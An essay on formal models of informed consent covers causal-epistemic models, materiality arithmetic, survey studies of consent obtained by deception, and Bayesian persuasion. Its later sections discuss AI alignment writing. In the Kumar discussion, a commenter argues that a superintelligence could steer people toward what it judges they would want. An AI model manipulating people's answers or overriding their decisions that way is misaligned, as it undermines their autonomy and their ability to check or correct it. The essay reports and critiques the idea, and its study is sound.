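Patients decide partly based on what they think an operation would cause. *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) combines causal models with epistemic logic. An epistemic causal model has three parts, ⟨S, F, T⟩. S lists the variables and their possible values, F contains the equations for how each variable depends on the others, and T is the set of value assignments the agent considers possible. Every assignment in T must satisfy the equations in F.

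Suppose an operation on the neck damages the patient's voice if a certain nerve lies in the surgeon's way. There are three yes-or-no variables and one equation: Damage = 1 if Operate = 1 and Nerve = 1, otherwise 0. Before the operation, G knows that Operate = 0 but does not know where her nerve lies, so T contains two assignments. To represent her thinking about what would happen if she agreed, we apply the intervention do(Operate=1) to each of them:

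| | Before | After do(Operate=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve not in the way | Operate 0, Nerve 0, Damage 0 | Operate 1, Nerve 0, Damage 0 |
| Nerve in the way | Operate 0, Nerve 1, Damage 0 | Operate 1, Nerve 1, Damage 1 |

After the intervention, Damage is 0 in one assignment and 1 in the other, so G does not know whether the operation would damage her voice. She does know that if she had the operation and her voice was fine, the nerve was not in the way. An ordinary causal model could represent what the operation would do, but not what G knows about it.

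The model's main limitation is that it has only one set of equations, and G knows all of them. As Barbero and colleagues point out, their model therefore cannot represent uncertainty about what causes what. In this example, G is sure that surgery damages the voice when the nerve is in the way, and is unsure only about her own anatomy. Real patients are often unsure whether an operation can cause a certain injury at all, and Canterbury seems to have had no idea that his could cause paralysis.

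We can partly solve this problem by adding a variable, Harmful, and the equation Damage = 1 if Operate, Nerve and Harmful are all 1. G's doubt about the causal law then becomes doubt about the value of Harmful. But the modeller has to list in advance every causal law that G might consider, and G is still aware of all of them. To model a patient who has never thought about her voice, we would need to give her fewer variables than her surgeon.

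Consent also involves at least two people, but the basic model has only one agent. That agent knows about every intervention, so after do(Operate=1) she knows that the operation has happened. This makes sense when G is thinking through her own options. But we can't use the model to work out what Vincent would believe if his doctor secretly switched to a larger needle, because in the model he would know about the switch. A model of consent would have to give G and R separate beliefs about the equations and let R act without G noticing.

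### Calculating whether a fact is material

On the strict reading, a fact is material if learning it would change G's answer. To apply this test, we need numbers for both what G believes and how much she values each outcome. Suppose G is a patient who values having no operation at 80 and a successful operation at 100. Nobody has told her that there is a 5 per cent chance of permanent damage to her voice, so she values the operation at 100 and agrees to it.

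If living with a damaged voice is worth 0 to her, the operation is really worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95. That is more than 80, so she would still agree and the risk is not material. For a professional singer, a damaged voice might be worth −400, which makes the operation worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−400) = 75. That is below 80, so she would refuse.

The operation breaks even, at exactly 80, when the complication is valued at −300. The first patient would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent, but the singer would accept only up to 4 per cent. A 5 per cent risk is therefore material for the singer but not for the first patient, which illustrates why the UK Supreme Court refused to define material risks by a percentage.

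The legal test of materiality is weaker than the strict test. The first patient would probably attach significance to a 5 per cent risk of losing her voice, even though she would still agree to the operation, so a doctor should tell her about it. The strict test applies when the patient sues, because she usually has to show that the missing warning caused her injury, which it did not if she would have agreed anyway.

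Suppose instead that the operation has two risks the patient has not heard of, and each lowers its value by 12. For example, each could be a 5 per cent chance of an outcome 240 points worse than success.

| What the patient knows about | Value of operating | Value of not operating | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk | 100 | 80 | Agrees |
| The first risk only | 88 | 80 | Agrees |
| The second risk only | 88 | 80 | Agrees |
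| Both risks | 76 | 80 | Refuses |

A doctor who applied the strict test to each of the two risks separately would find neither material, and could withhold both from a patient who would have refused the operation if told about both. Once the patient has heard about the first risk, the second becomes material, so whether a fact is material depends on what she already knows. The reference to a "cluster of risks" in Canterbury avoids the mistake of testing each risk separately.

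Facts can also cancel each other out. If the patient's condition will get worse without treatment, so that not operating is really worth only 70, she would agree even after hearing about both risks, because operating is still worth 76. It is therefore better to compare the answer she gave with the answer she would have given if she had known all the relevant facts that R knew or should have known, since finding some set of facts that would have changed her mind is not enough.

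In Montgomery's case, the Scottish judges asked what she would have done if she had been told about the very small risk of a grave injury to her baby, and found that she still would not have chosen a caesarean. The UK Supreme Court held that they should have asked how she would have reacted to the 9–10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia and a discussion of everything it could involve, including emergency procedures that can be traumatic, severe tearing and bleeding for the mother, and injury to the baby. Considering these together, the Supreme Court concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean.

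In all these calculations, we decide whether a fact is material by working out what G would choose if she knew it. So the strict test already relies on a hypothetical choice, even though the patient has actually agreed to something, and it requires her values. We use the values she has, changing her beliefs but leaving the −400 unchanged, without asking whether a wiser person would care so much about singing.

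Before an operation, the doctor can avoid the calculation by telling the patient about the risks and asking her. Afterwards, a court has to work out what she would have chosen, and her testimony may be unreliable because she now knows how things turned out. The D.C. Circuit therefore asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. If that person does not sing for a living, the value of the operation is 95 and the singer loses her case, although she would have refused. The UK Supreme Court asked what Montgomery herself would have decided. It relied less on her testimony than on the worries she had expressed at the time and her obstetrician's testimony that she would no doubt have requested a caesarean.

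The arithmetic idealises the patient by assuming that she would weigh a 5 per cent risk correctly. According to *Improving risk communication*, a trial of visual aids for neurosurgical consent, most adults have difficulty converting "1 in 1,000" into 0.1 per cent, and presenting the same figures differently changes what people decide. A singer who misjudged the number might agree to the operation after hearing about the risk, but would have refused if she had understood it. What she would choose if told can therefore differ from what she would choose if she understood. The second is closer to what informed consent is supposed to protect, but to find it we have to correct her reasoning as well as her information.

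## Agreement obtained by a lie

Marvin has a sore ankle and is considering an operation to repair a tendon. He would refuse if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor knows that Marvin's insurance will not pay, but tells him that it will, and Marvin says yes. Montgomery's obstetrician did not tell her about a risk, whereas Marvin's doctor gives him a false belief to get his agreement. Judges often write that consent obtained by fraud is no consent at all, and most philosophers who discuss such cases agree.

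In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave 97 American adults Marvin's story and asked whether he had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Two-thirds chose a number above 50, and 35 per cent chose 100.

### What people say when the lie was decisive

Sommers wrote more than a dozen stories like Marvin's. In each, R knows that G would refuse if she knew a certain fact, lies to her about it, and gets her agreement.

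| What R lied about | Participants | Average rating of consent |
|---|---|---|
| What the police were searching a flat for | 58 | 82 |
| Whether a sexual partner was married | 100 | 77 |
| Whether a house had termites | 48 | 73 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Whether insurance would pay for surgery | 97 | 67 |
| Whether a sexual partner had HIV, which he then passed on | 52 | 49 |

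All of these except the HIV story gave similar results in a nationally representative sample. Participants still disapproved of the liars, rating the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and his likeability 13.

Perhaps they meant only that G had said yes. To check this, Sommers had 111 people read about a woman who sleeps with a man either because he lies about being married or because he threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret. She agrees in both versions, but participants rated her consent at 76 on average for the lie and 31 for the threat. Many explained that the deceived woman had still made her own choice.

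Another experiment tested whether a deceived "yes" changes what R may do. Before Sophia's ankle surgery, her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her other foot while she is under anaesthetic. She wants this only if her insurance pays. In one version he tells her truthfully that it will not, she says no, and he operates on the bunion anyway. In the other he lies, she says yes, and he operates. The average consent rating was 8 when she had refused and 42 when he had lied. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes when he had lied than when she had refused.

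Sommers concludes that people treat agreement obtained by deception as real consent. The result for Sophia supports a weaker conclusion, because 42 is below the midpoint of the scale. When participants had to vote as jurors, 60 per cent of those who read about the lie said the surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69 per cent of those who read about the refusal, a difference that was not statistically significant. For this operation, at least, people seem to have thought the lie weakened Sophia's consent but did not eliminate it.

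One possible explanation comes from *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022), which separates the ability to make reasoned decisions from its use. In one experiment, 384 people read about a patient who agrees to surgery and rated his consent on a seven-point scale. They rated it at 6.15 when he thought the decision through. When he was able to do so but instead acted on impulse, gave in to his friends, followed a superstition or ignored important information, and so made the wrong choice for himself, they rated it at 5.93, not significantly lower. Only a patient who lacked the ability got a clearly lower rating, 5.21. A deceived person also keeps her ability to reason, though she reasons from a false premise. But these stories did not involve lies, so people may think about deception differently.

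### Lies about the act and lies about the reasons for it

Most people do think some lies defeat consent. In another of Sommers's experiments, a woman believes she is agreeing to sex with her boyfriend, but the man is his twin brother. The average rating of consent was 26, compared with 79 for a lie about being married. Both women wanted to go ahead at the time, so people cannot mean wanting it when they talk about consent.

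An old legal distinction fits this result. In fraud in the factum, G agrees to one act and R does another. In fraud in the inducement, R does what G agreed to but has lied about something that gave her a reason to agree. Traditionally, only fraud in the factum prevents consent. On this view, the twin commits fraud in the factum, because the partner's identity counts as part of the act, while the married man commits fraud in the inducement.

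The distinction depends heavily on how one describes the act. In 1888, a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama by promising her work as a governess, when he planned to put her in a brothel. Two years later, a court in the same state considered the case of a man who had boarded a ship to Mexico for a railway job that he was told paid 35 dollars a month but really paid one Mexican dollar. The judges called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime". Both lies concern only the inducement if the act is boarding a ship to a certain country, but they concern the act itself if it is leaving to take up a certain job on certain terms.

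Lay people seem to make a similar distinction. Sommers had 604 people each read about a medical examination, a tattoo or a purchase. In the examination, Brett volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of students because he wants to do something useful. In one version the professor says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears. In the other he lies about whether the students will learn anything. Participants recognised that Brett cared more about the students' learning, yet they saw less consent when the professor examined the wrong part of his body. Sommers found the same pattern for the tattoo and the purchase. She objects that this makes ordinary consent a poor protection for autonomy, since Brett does not get to decide which facts his consent depends on.

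To use this distinction in a model, we would need to identify the act without first asking what G consented to. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023) examined two linguistic tests of how people divide up actions. The "by" test, which concerns whether someone did one thing by doing another, predicted judgments of consent, but a test of what someone was "basically doing" did not.

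People may say that G consented and still think she should not be bound by the agreement. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska (2025) asked 830 German students and 885 online participants in Germany, Italy and the US about nine lies in business negotiations. If a seller had lied about a machine's performance, 86 per cent of the students and 80 per cent of the Italians would let the buyer cancel the contract. At most 12 per cent of any sample would let the seller cancel because the buyer had lied about the highest price he would pay. Sommers infers from the termite story that people consider contracts binding despite fraud, but the later results suggest that many do not when the lie is about what the buyer is getting.

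### Dougherty's argument about deal-breakers

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, defends a much stricter view than most of these participants hold. A deal-breaker is a fact that would make G refuse if she knew it, so it is material in the strict sense. Suppose a man lies about his profession to a woman he wants to sleep with, and his real profession is a deal-breaker for her. Dougherty argues that the lie defeats her consent. Since sex without consent is seriously wrong, he concludes that getting sex by telling this lie is seriously wrong too.

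The argument relies on the idea that G permits only what she intends to permit. If a woman refuses to sleep with soldiers, she does not intend to permit sex with a soldier, so sex with a man who hides that he is one falls outside her permission. Dougherty does not dismiss a lie about a job as trivial compared with impersonating someone's partner. He thinks each person is entitled to decide which features of sex matter to them, and that ranking these features on their behalf is a kind of moralism. He also does not think harm explains what is wrong with such lies, because a lie that nobody discovers may do no harm and still be seriously wrong.

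Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, objects that the argument applies to far more than sex, and that deception helps social life run smoothly. A guest might praise her host's terrible cooking, knowing that he would never invite her again if she told him the truth. On Dougherty's view, she seems to enter his house without valid consent the next time she comes to dinner. When journalists used false CVs to get jobs at a grocery chain they were investigating, a US appeals court rejected the similar conclusion that lying on a CV makes a new employee a trespasser.

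Dougherty could reply that the guest does lack permission, but that entering a dining room without permission is a much smaller wrong than having sex without it. This explains why we don't condemn her, but it still implies that she is a trespasser, which is hard to believe.

Sommers quotes Manson's suggestion that only extremely strong deal-breakers defeat consent. Most people care more about who their partner is than about their partner's job. But someone may care just as much about the job, and in her case Manson's suggestion would give the same answer as Dougherty's.

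Tilton and Ichikawa raise a different objection in *Not What I Agreed To*. They think the deceived person's consent is valid, but that in serious cases it is not consent to the act that took place. Conventions about what words mean help determine what G agreed to. Agreeing to sex with a condom does not cover sex without one, whereas a white lie about someone's tastes usually does not change the act agreed to. Their view keeps Dougherty's idea that permission has limits, but G's private deal-breakers no longer set those limits.

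Dougherty's point about individual choice is still a problem for this view, because conventions reflect what most people care about. G could solve this by stating her condition openly, as the woman in Sommers's story does when she says she will not sleep with married men. If a stated condition becomes part of what "yes" means in that conversation, her consent does not cover sex with the married man. Yet most of Sommers's participants said she had consented.

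The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld cites such lies to argue against defining rape as sex without consent. If lies defeat consent, he argues, that definition makes someone who lies about their college a rapist, so the law should keep its requirement of force. *No Way Around Consent* (2013) replies that Rubenfeld's own principle, a right to physical control over one's body, also relies on consent and so cannot exclude rape by deception. Dougherty's conclusion is about morality, and one can accept it without thinking every such lie should be a crime.

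### Defining lies and deception

Logicians who study lying, including Chiaki Sakama and Hans van Ditmarsch, start from the traditional idea that a liar says something they believe to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. Let Say_{R→G} p mean that R tells G that p, and let I_R mean "R intends that". R lies to G about p when:

Say_{R→G} p ∧ B_R ¬p ∧ I_R B_G p

This definition does not require p to be false. If Marvin's insurer changed its policy that morning and will now pay, his doctor has still lied, but Marvin's belief is true. The definition also does not require the hearer to believe the lie. Van Ditmarsch models a lie as an action whose effect on the hearer's beliefs depends on the kind of hearer. A credulous hearer accepts whatever she is told, while a sceptical one accepts it only if it is consistent with what she already believes.

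Deception requires that someone come to believe something false. On a simple definition, R deceives G about p if R intentionally causes G to believe p, p is false, and R believes that p is false. R can do this without lying, for example by choosing which truths to mention.

### Three conditions on false beliefs

We can now compare three belief conditions for valid consent:

- **Act:** G has no false belief about the act.
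- **Cause:** G has no false belief that R caused.
- **Refusal:** G has no false belief without which G would have refused.

Marvin's insurance will not pay in any of the variants below. Let Told be 1 if his doctor says that it will, Misread be 1 if Marvin has misread his policy, and Pays be 1 if he would be willing to pay for the operation himself. His belief that the insurance will pay, and his answer, follow from two equations:

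- Belief = 1 if Told = 1 or Misread = 1, otherwise 0
- Answer = 1 if Belief = 1 or Pays = 1, otherwise 0

The doctor caused Marvin's false belief if setting Told to 0, written do(Told=0), makes Belief drop to 0. Marvin would have refused without that belief if do(Belief=0) makes Answer drop to 0. For the act condition, we count only who operates, what they do and on which part of the body.

| Variant | Told, Misread, Pays | Act | Cause | Refusal |
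|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive lie | 1, 0, 0 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Idle lie | 1, 0, 1 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Honest mistake that the doctor notices | 0, 1, 0 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Mistake that nobody notices | 0, 1, 0 | Met | Met | Not met |

The act condition is closest to the survey answers and to the traditional rule about fraud in the factum. It allows Marvin's consent despite the decisive lie and rules out consent to the twin and to the examination of Brett's ears. It fits the HIV story less well, since participants were divided over that story. Sommers's stories contain only decisive lies, so we cannot learn from them how people would judge the other three variants. The nearest evidence is that people still tended to accept the consent of the patient who ignored important information.

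The cause condition is too strict about the idle lie. If Marvin would happily have paid, he can complain that his doctor lied, but it is hard to see why the operation itself was unauthorised.

The refusal condition matches Dougherty's argument, which depends on what G intends to permit, not on where her mistake came from. The argument therefore also seems to invalidate consent when nobody notices the mistake. That would include the employee's consent to the motorbike ride, even though that consent seems valid.

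The contract rules that Jung and colleagues describe depend on whether the lie caused the agreement and whether the deceived party would have refused had they known the truth. In Italy, the deceived party can cancel only if they would have refused. German law requires an intentional lie that led them to agree, and American law generally also requires that the lie be material and that relying on it be reasonable. These rules on deceit apply to only one of the four variants, the decisive lie.

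None of the three conditions separates the last two variants, because none depends on what the doctor knows. Yet a doctor who sees that Marvin has misread his policy, and stays silent to get his agreement, takes advantage of him much as Miguel's doctor did by hiding a risk. One could say that consent is invalid if G has a decisive false belief that R either caused or knowingly exploited. This condition rules out the decisive lie and the mistake that the doctor notices, but allows the other two. It also covers a doctor who repeats a falsehood that Marvin already believes. Under do(Told=0) Marvin would still believe it, so the lie did not cause his belief, but the doctor exploited it.

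A harder case for this combined condition is one in which the doctor misreads the insurer's letter and tells Marvin in good faith that the insurance will pay. Under the condition, his consent is invalid because she caused a decisive false belief, although she neither lied nor deceived him. If we instead require a lie, his consent is valid, although he has the same false belief from the same source as when the doctor lied.

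## Agreement obtained with selected truths

Marvin's doctor got him to agree by telling him something false. A consent-seeker can also get someone to agree by controlling which truths that person learns. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study how much this can achieve when the other person reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the consent-seeker is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the outcome to a judge. The same numbers apply to a clinic that wants clients to agree to a treatment.

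### Sixty agreements from thirty suitable clients

The treatment suits 30 per cent of the clinic's clients, and nobody can tell which ones without a test. A suited client gains as much from it as an unsuited client loses, so a client agrees if the chance that it suits her is at least 50 per cent. The clinic chooses a test, tells clients how it works, and always reports the result.

With no test, everyone refuses. With a test that is always right, 30 per cent agree. The clinic does better with a test that comes out "suitable" for every suited client and also for 3 in 7 of the unsuited ones. By Bayes' rule, a client who gets this result has the following chance of being suited:

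0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for her to agree. In the table, treating a suited client counts as +1 and treating an unsuited client counts as −1.

| Test (100 clients) | Agree | Suited among them | Total benefit to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong for 3 in 7 unsuited clients | 60 | 30 | 0 |

No test can get more than 60 agreements, because the clients' probabilities must average 30 per cent across all the results. With 60 clients at 50 per cent and 40 at zero, they already do. If a client at exactly 50 per cent might refuse, the clinic can make the test wrong for 2 in 5 unsuited clients. Then 58 clients agree, each with a probability of 52 per cent.

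The clients as a group are no worse off than they would be with no test, but they get none of the benefit that the accurate test would have given them. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in sales. A car dealer who frankly tells some customers that a car is wrong for them gains credibility with the rest, and the dealer does best when that credibility is just enough to make them buy.

The clinic can get agreement without reporting every result. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) consider a sender who runs tests in private and shows only the results it likes, but cannot fake any. Suppose the clinic secretly tests each client twice and shows her a single "suitable" result if it gets one. If each test is wrong for about 24 per cent of unsuited clients, about 3 in 7 of them will get at least one wrong result (1 − 0.756² ≈ 0.43). A client who took the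 result at face value would think she had a 64 per cent chance of being suited. A client who knew what the clinic was doing would put the chance at 50 per cent and still agree.

Suspicion can sometimes protect people. Drug companies register some trials in advance but can run others later and withhold the results. Merck, for instance, delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. With such companies in mind, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that a sender does worse if the receiver is unsure enough about how many hidden tests the sender can run, and if the sender would still gain from another test after its best public one. Our clinic would gain nothing from another test, since the clients with a good result have already agreed and the others know that the treatment does not suit them. If the clinic also sold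 a shorter course to half-convinced clients, it would be tempted to test them again, and their suspicion could reduce its sales.

### Where the fault lies

The client who agrees has no false belief. She thinks her chance is 50 per cent, and exactly half the people with her result are suited. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, calls such beliefs well calibrated. Her consent therefore meets the act, cause and refusal conditions, and the combined condition, which covers mistakes that R knowingly exploits. By the simple definition of deception, the clinic has not deceived her.

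Knowing how the clinic designed the test does not protect her. She already knows that the clinic picked it to get as many agreements as possible, and her chance is still 50 per cent. The design matters more to a client who thinks "suitable" means certainly suitable. She has a false belief, so the earlier conditions apply to her. Many real clients may make this mistake, since people have so much trouble with percentages. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be the reason.

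If nothing is wrong with the client's beliefs, the problem may be the clinic's choice of test. Suppose the accurate test would cost no more. Unlike Miguel's doctor, the clinic isn't hiding anything it knows, because it never learns which of the 60 clients are suited. But Bromwich and Millum (2013) add in a footnote to *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* that a researcher also exercises illegitimate control by choosing not to learn a fact that she has reason to think would matter to the participant. This description fits the clinic well, since it could have learned who was suited by using the accurate test.

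Suppose a second clinic uses the same weak test because no better one exists. Its clients have the same evidence and beliefs and give the same answers, but their consent seems valid. They knowingly take a gamble, much as the tenant did at the intercom. The clinics differ in what they could have found out, and a record of the clients' beliefs will not show that difference. Some clinics fall in between because their accurate test is expensive or painful. To judge those, we would need to know how much trouble R is obliged to take for G. A doctor plausibly owes a patient more than a car dealer owes a customer, but that is a moral premise that a formal model has to take as an input.

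The clinic's reason for choosing the test may also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments, because a manipulator cares whether a reason persuades, not whether it justifies anything. In one of Gorin's cases, a candidate argues persuasively for popular policies only to win office and carry out an unpopular climate policy. A causal model could test for this motive by making the clinic's income the same whatever clients answer and checking whether the clinic switches to the accurate test. The first clinic presumably would, and the second has nothing to switch to. But Gorin does not think manipulation is always wrong, so showing that the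 clinic manipulated its clients would not by itself show that their consent is invalid.

The remaining candidate condition is that the client would still agree under full information. Of the 60 who agree, 30 would refuse if they knew the truth. This condition picks out the people who lose, but it makes one client's consent valid and another's invalid even when they have identical evidence and nobody can tell them apart. It also invalidates half the agreements at the second clinic, as well as Miguel's consent to an injection with a risk that no scientist knew about.

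One possible repair comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow, who let the "state of the world" be the result of the most informative test the sender could run. If full information means only that result, the second clinic's clients already have it. The condition then classifies both clinics correctly, but it depends on which tests R had available, so it is no longer independent of the condition on R's choice.

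We could also ask the client a different hypothetical question: would she like the accurate test before she decides? Agreeing at once is worth 0 to her on average. With the accurate test, she would go ahead only if the treatment suited her, so taking the test first is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. She would therefore want the test, and we can work this out from her own values and beliefs without idealizing either.

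But she can't force the clinic to offer it. The clinic can ignore a threat to walk away, because walking away is no better for her than agreeing. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a receiver would get full disclosure if she could commit in advance to refusing without it. A rule that voids agreements obtained with a needlessly weak test would have the same effect for every client, because the clinic would rather have 30 valid agreements than none.

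### When the stronger party means well

We could at least object to the clinic's motive. In the July 2024 forum post *Consent across power differentials*, the AI alignment researcher Ramana Kumar posed the harder problem of how to respect the wishes of someone you have a lot of control over, when respecting them is all you want to do. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and do in any situation she sets up, including how the child will react to each way she might word a question.

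Suppose a babysitter is putting a child to bed. If she asks, "Do you want to go to bed?", he will say no. If she asks, "Red pyjamas or blue?", he will pick blue and go up cheerfully. If she mentions that there is time for a story upstairs, he will ask to go. Nothing she says is false. But she knows how he will respond to each of these, and to her saying nothing, so in choosing what to say she also chooses his answer.

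At the clinic, a client's answer depends only on the facts she has:

Answer = f(Facts)

For the child, it also depends on how the babysitter presents them, and she knows the function f:

Answer = f(Facts, Presentation)

Giving him all the facts therefore doesn't determine what he will say. The same can happen with adults. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor has already decided not to give a 90-year-old patient a treatment she is demanding. He tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, and she decides against it. If he had said that 90 per cent survive, she would have kept insisting. Both sentences state the same fact, so her answer under full information depends on which one the doctor chooses.

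Requiring a better sign of respect than a "yes" does not solve this. The babysitter might also require that the child be happy, not feel pushed, and have no regrets the next morning, but these all depend on how she presents the choice, so she can predict them and pick a presentation that satisfies them. Kumar claims that any such indicator can be steered, even inadvertently. A commenter on the post compares this to powerful people who want to avoid sycophants. If they ask not to be flattered, the sycophants also have to avoid seeming sycophantic. The babysitter could toss a coin to decide what to say, but she would still choose the options.

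Kumar thinks it is a mistake to look for one moment of agreement followed by an action, and that much of respecting people lies in giving them recourse, room to change their minds, and the chance to notice things they could not have anticipated. The clinic example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the treatment takes ten sessions, clients find out after the first whether it suits them, and those who leave then bear only a tenth of the full loss. Agreeing is now worthwhile at any chance of benefit above 1 in 11, so all 100 clients agree without a test, but much less depends on that first agreement because the 70 whom the treatment doesn't suit leave after one session. The clients' total benefit is 30 − 7 = 23, close to the 30 they would get from the accurate test.

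This works because, in the first session, the clients learn something that the clinic does not control. But the babysitter may be able to predict whether the child will change his mind, and so arrange the outcome. Over a longer relationship, the stronger party can also change what the other person wants, which no condition on beliefs would detect. Kukla (2021), in *A Nonideal Theory of Sexual Consent*, argues that when power relations compromise people's autonomy, their consent needs social support, including trust, standing in a community and the ability to leave. Some of that support comes from third parties, who may be harder for the stronger party to influence.

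Kumar suspects that the only true solution is to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, but doubts that anyone can remove it completely. Some commenters agree. Others reply that it should not be removed with young children or declining elderly people, because that would mean abandoning a duty to care for them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) turns this idea into an objective for AI systems, which would explicitly empower people and manage the balance of power between people and AI. The paper's measure covers a wide variety of possible human goals, so a system could not raise its score just by getting someone to say yes. But empowering someone is not the same as having her permission, and a stranger who gives the tenant more options in life still may not walk into her flat.

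Another suggestion in the comments is that the more powerful party should know less about the other. Parents who respect a child's privacy can't meddle in what they don't see, and a babysitter who didn't know how the child would react to each question couldn't choose his answer. She would also be worse at noticing danger. A different commenter would want a superintelligence to build an accurate model of them, make the model as intelligent as itself, and negotiate with it as an equal. The two sides would then be evenly matched, but the agreement would come from a much cleverer version of the person, and that version may want different things.

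One commenter is willing to give up on consent in such cases. The commenter argues that consent assumes each person is the best one available to make decisions about their own well-being, which would no longer be true next to a superintelligence that cared about them. In the commenter's view, such a system should let people decide where they can understand the options, and otherwise steer them towards what they would agree to if they were as intelligent as it is. Kumar is wary of this kind of paternalism. It is obviously right for a baby crawling towards a hot stove, but for an adult, the system would have to work out what she would say if she were far more intelligent, and she could not check its answer.

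## Assistants that wait for an informed instruction

An AI system could avoid some of this guesswork by doing nothing until someone gives it an instruction that they understand. In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski sketched a household robot that works this way, as an alternative to systems that learn what people value and then try to bring it about.

The robot stays where its owner puts it until it is confident that she has read the instruction booklet. Meanwhile it watches her, which might violate her informed consent, so the packaging warns about this prominently. If the robot infers that she hasn't understood the warning, it may shut itself off. The booklet suggests that she begin by agreeing to discuss her commands, which permits the robot to ask what they mean and explain their likely consequences. Even then it won't pry into her private life to learn more about her values,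 because people don't expect a talk about household tasks to lead to that.

Demski is partly motivated by a thought experiment about a golem that hates every moment of its existence and would prefer to die. It can't admit this to itself and believes that it loves life. With enough thought it might realise the truth, but not for a long time. A system that acted on the golem's underlying preference would kill it, but Demski's robot would not, because the golem has not agreed. The robot could talk to the golem about what it wants, but could not try to convince it that it wants to die.

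### When the robot should ask

Demski lets the robot infer some consent. If it knows that its owner likes cream in her coffee, it can add cream without asking. A rule that all consent must be explicit would, taken literally, require her to approve every movement of its arms. An explicit "yes" can also be worthless, for instance if someone has threatened her. Demski suggests that the robot could require more confidence when more is at stake, so that in practice it would ask before doing anything important. But it could misjudge what is important.

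Asking before every action also makes each question less informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that must decide when to ask a human, where asking carries a penalty and the human learns something from being asked. Suppose 90 per cent of a robot's errands are worth 1 to its owner, the other 10 per cent are worth −5, and only the robot knows which are which.

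If the robot asks only before harmful errands, she learns from the question that something is wrong and refuses. She gets an average of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 per errand, before subtracting the burden of asking. If it asks before every errand, she learns nothing from the question. Her best policy is then to always agree, which gives her 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 per errand, compared with 0 if she always refuses. This is less than half of what she gets when it asks selectively, and the robot has a record of her explicit consent to every harmful errand. Explaining what it knows would be better than either way of asking.

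A commenter on Demski's proposal suggests that the robot could restate commands in its own words. If the owner says she wants coffee in bed, the robot might ask whether she wants it poured in the bed. This lets them check whether they mean the same thing, which Vincent and his doctor failed to do with the needle.

### Bananas and hurricanes

Suppose the owner sends the robot out for bananas. Its movements disturb the air, and years later this may change which hurricanes form and which cities they destroy. She knows nothing about these effects, but her consent to the trip seems valid. Demski contrasts this with a robot that walks to the shop in just the right way to set off a series of hurricanes that causes an economic collapse. The owner would need to consent to that separately.

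The physical effects could be equally large in both cases, but the cases differ in how much the robot's choice changes the probabilities of the outcomes it can foresee. If a city has a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed whether or not the robot goes out, then as far as anyone can tell the trip doesn't affect the risk. But if the robot knows that a certain way of walking raises the chance to 60 per cent, the owner needs to know too. Demski notes that researchers face a similar problem with impact measures, which are meant to quantify how much an AI's action changes the world.

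This test is hard to meet if the robot can forecast much better than its owner. If it could predict the weather decades ahead, it would foresee that any route to the shop would change the weather in ways that save some cities and destroy others. She could hardly understand enough of this for an instruction to buy bananas to count as informed. We could require the robot to mention only material facts, but it would then have to predict which facts would change her answer.

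By Demski's own rough definition, a person gives informed consent when she wants the robot to do X and understands the consequences of its doing X, where X is something like a probability distribution over plans. The robot must therefore infer both what she believes (the "informed" part) and what she wants (the "consent" part). Demski concedes that this probably involves all the conceptual difficulties of learning people's values, and perhaps more. For example, the robot cannot infer what she wants from what she does without assumptions about how well she reasons.

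A commenter asks why anyone should build in respect for autonomy, since a system that learned people's values correctly would respect their autonomy if they valued it, and there would be no reason to impose it on them if they didn't. Demski replies that it is useful in case the learning goes wrong. The same reasoning supports corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Another commenter thinks informed consent may be easier to learn than human values because it is less complex. This is plausible for simple errands, since the robot can find out that its owner wants bananas without knowing what she thinks about most other things. But the second commenter adds that a partly corrigible system would try to become more corrigible because people would prefer that, while a system that only has to get consent has no similar reason to improve.

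Demski leaves other cases unresolved. A robot that needed everyone's consent might be unable to change a baby's nappy, and an action that affects the whole future might require consent from everybody.

### What someone would allow and what they have allowed

How much must the robot know before it acts on someone's consent? Steglich-Petersen and Munch, in *Proper address and epistemic conditions for acting on sexual consent*, discuss a case by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Sally tells some trustworthy friends that she consents to having sex with Sam that evening, and they tell Sam. Lackey argues that Sam knows Sally consents but still must not act on it, because he has not heard it from her.

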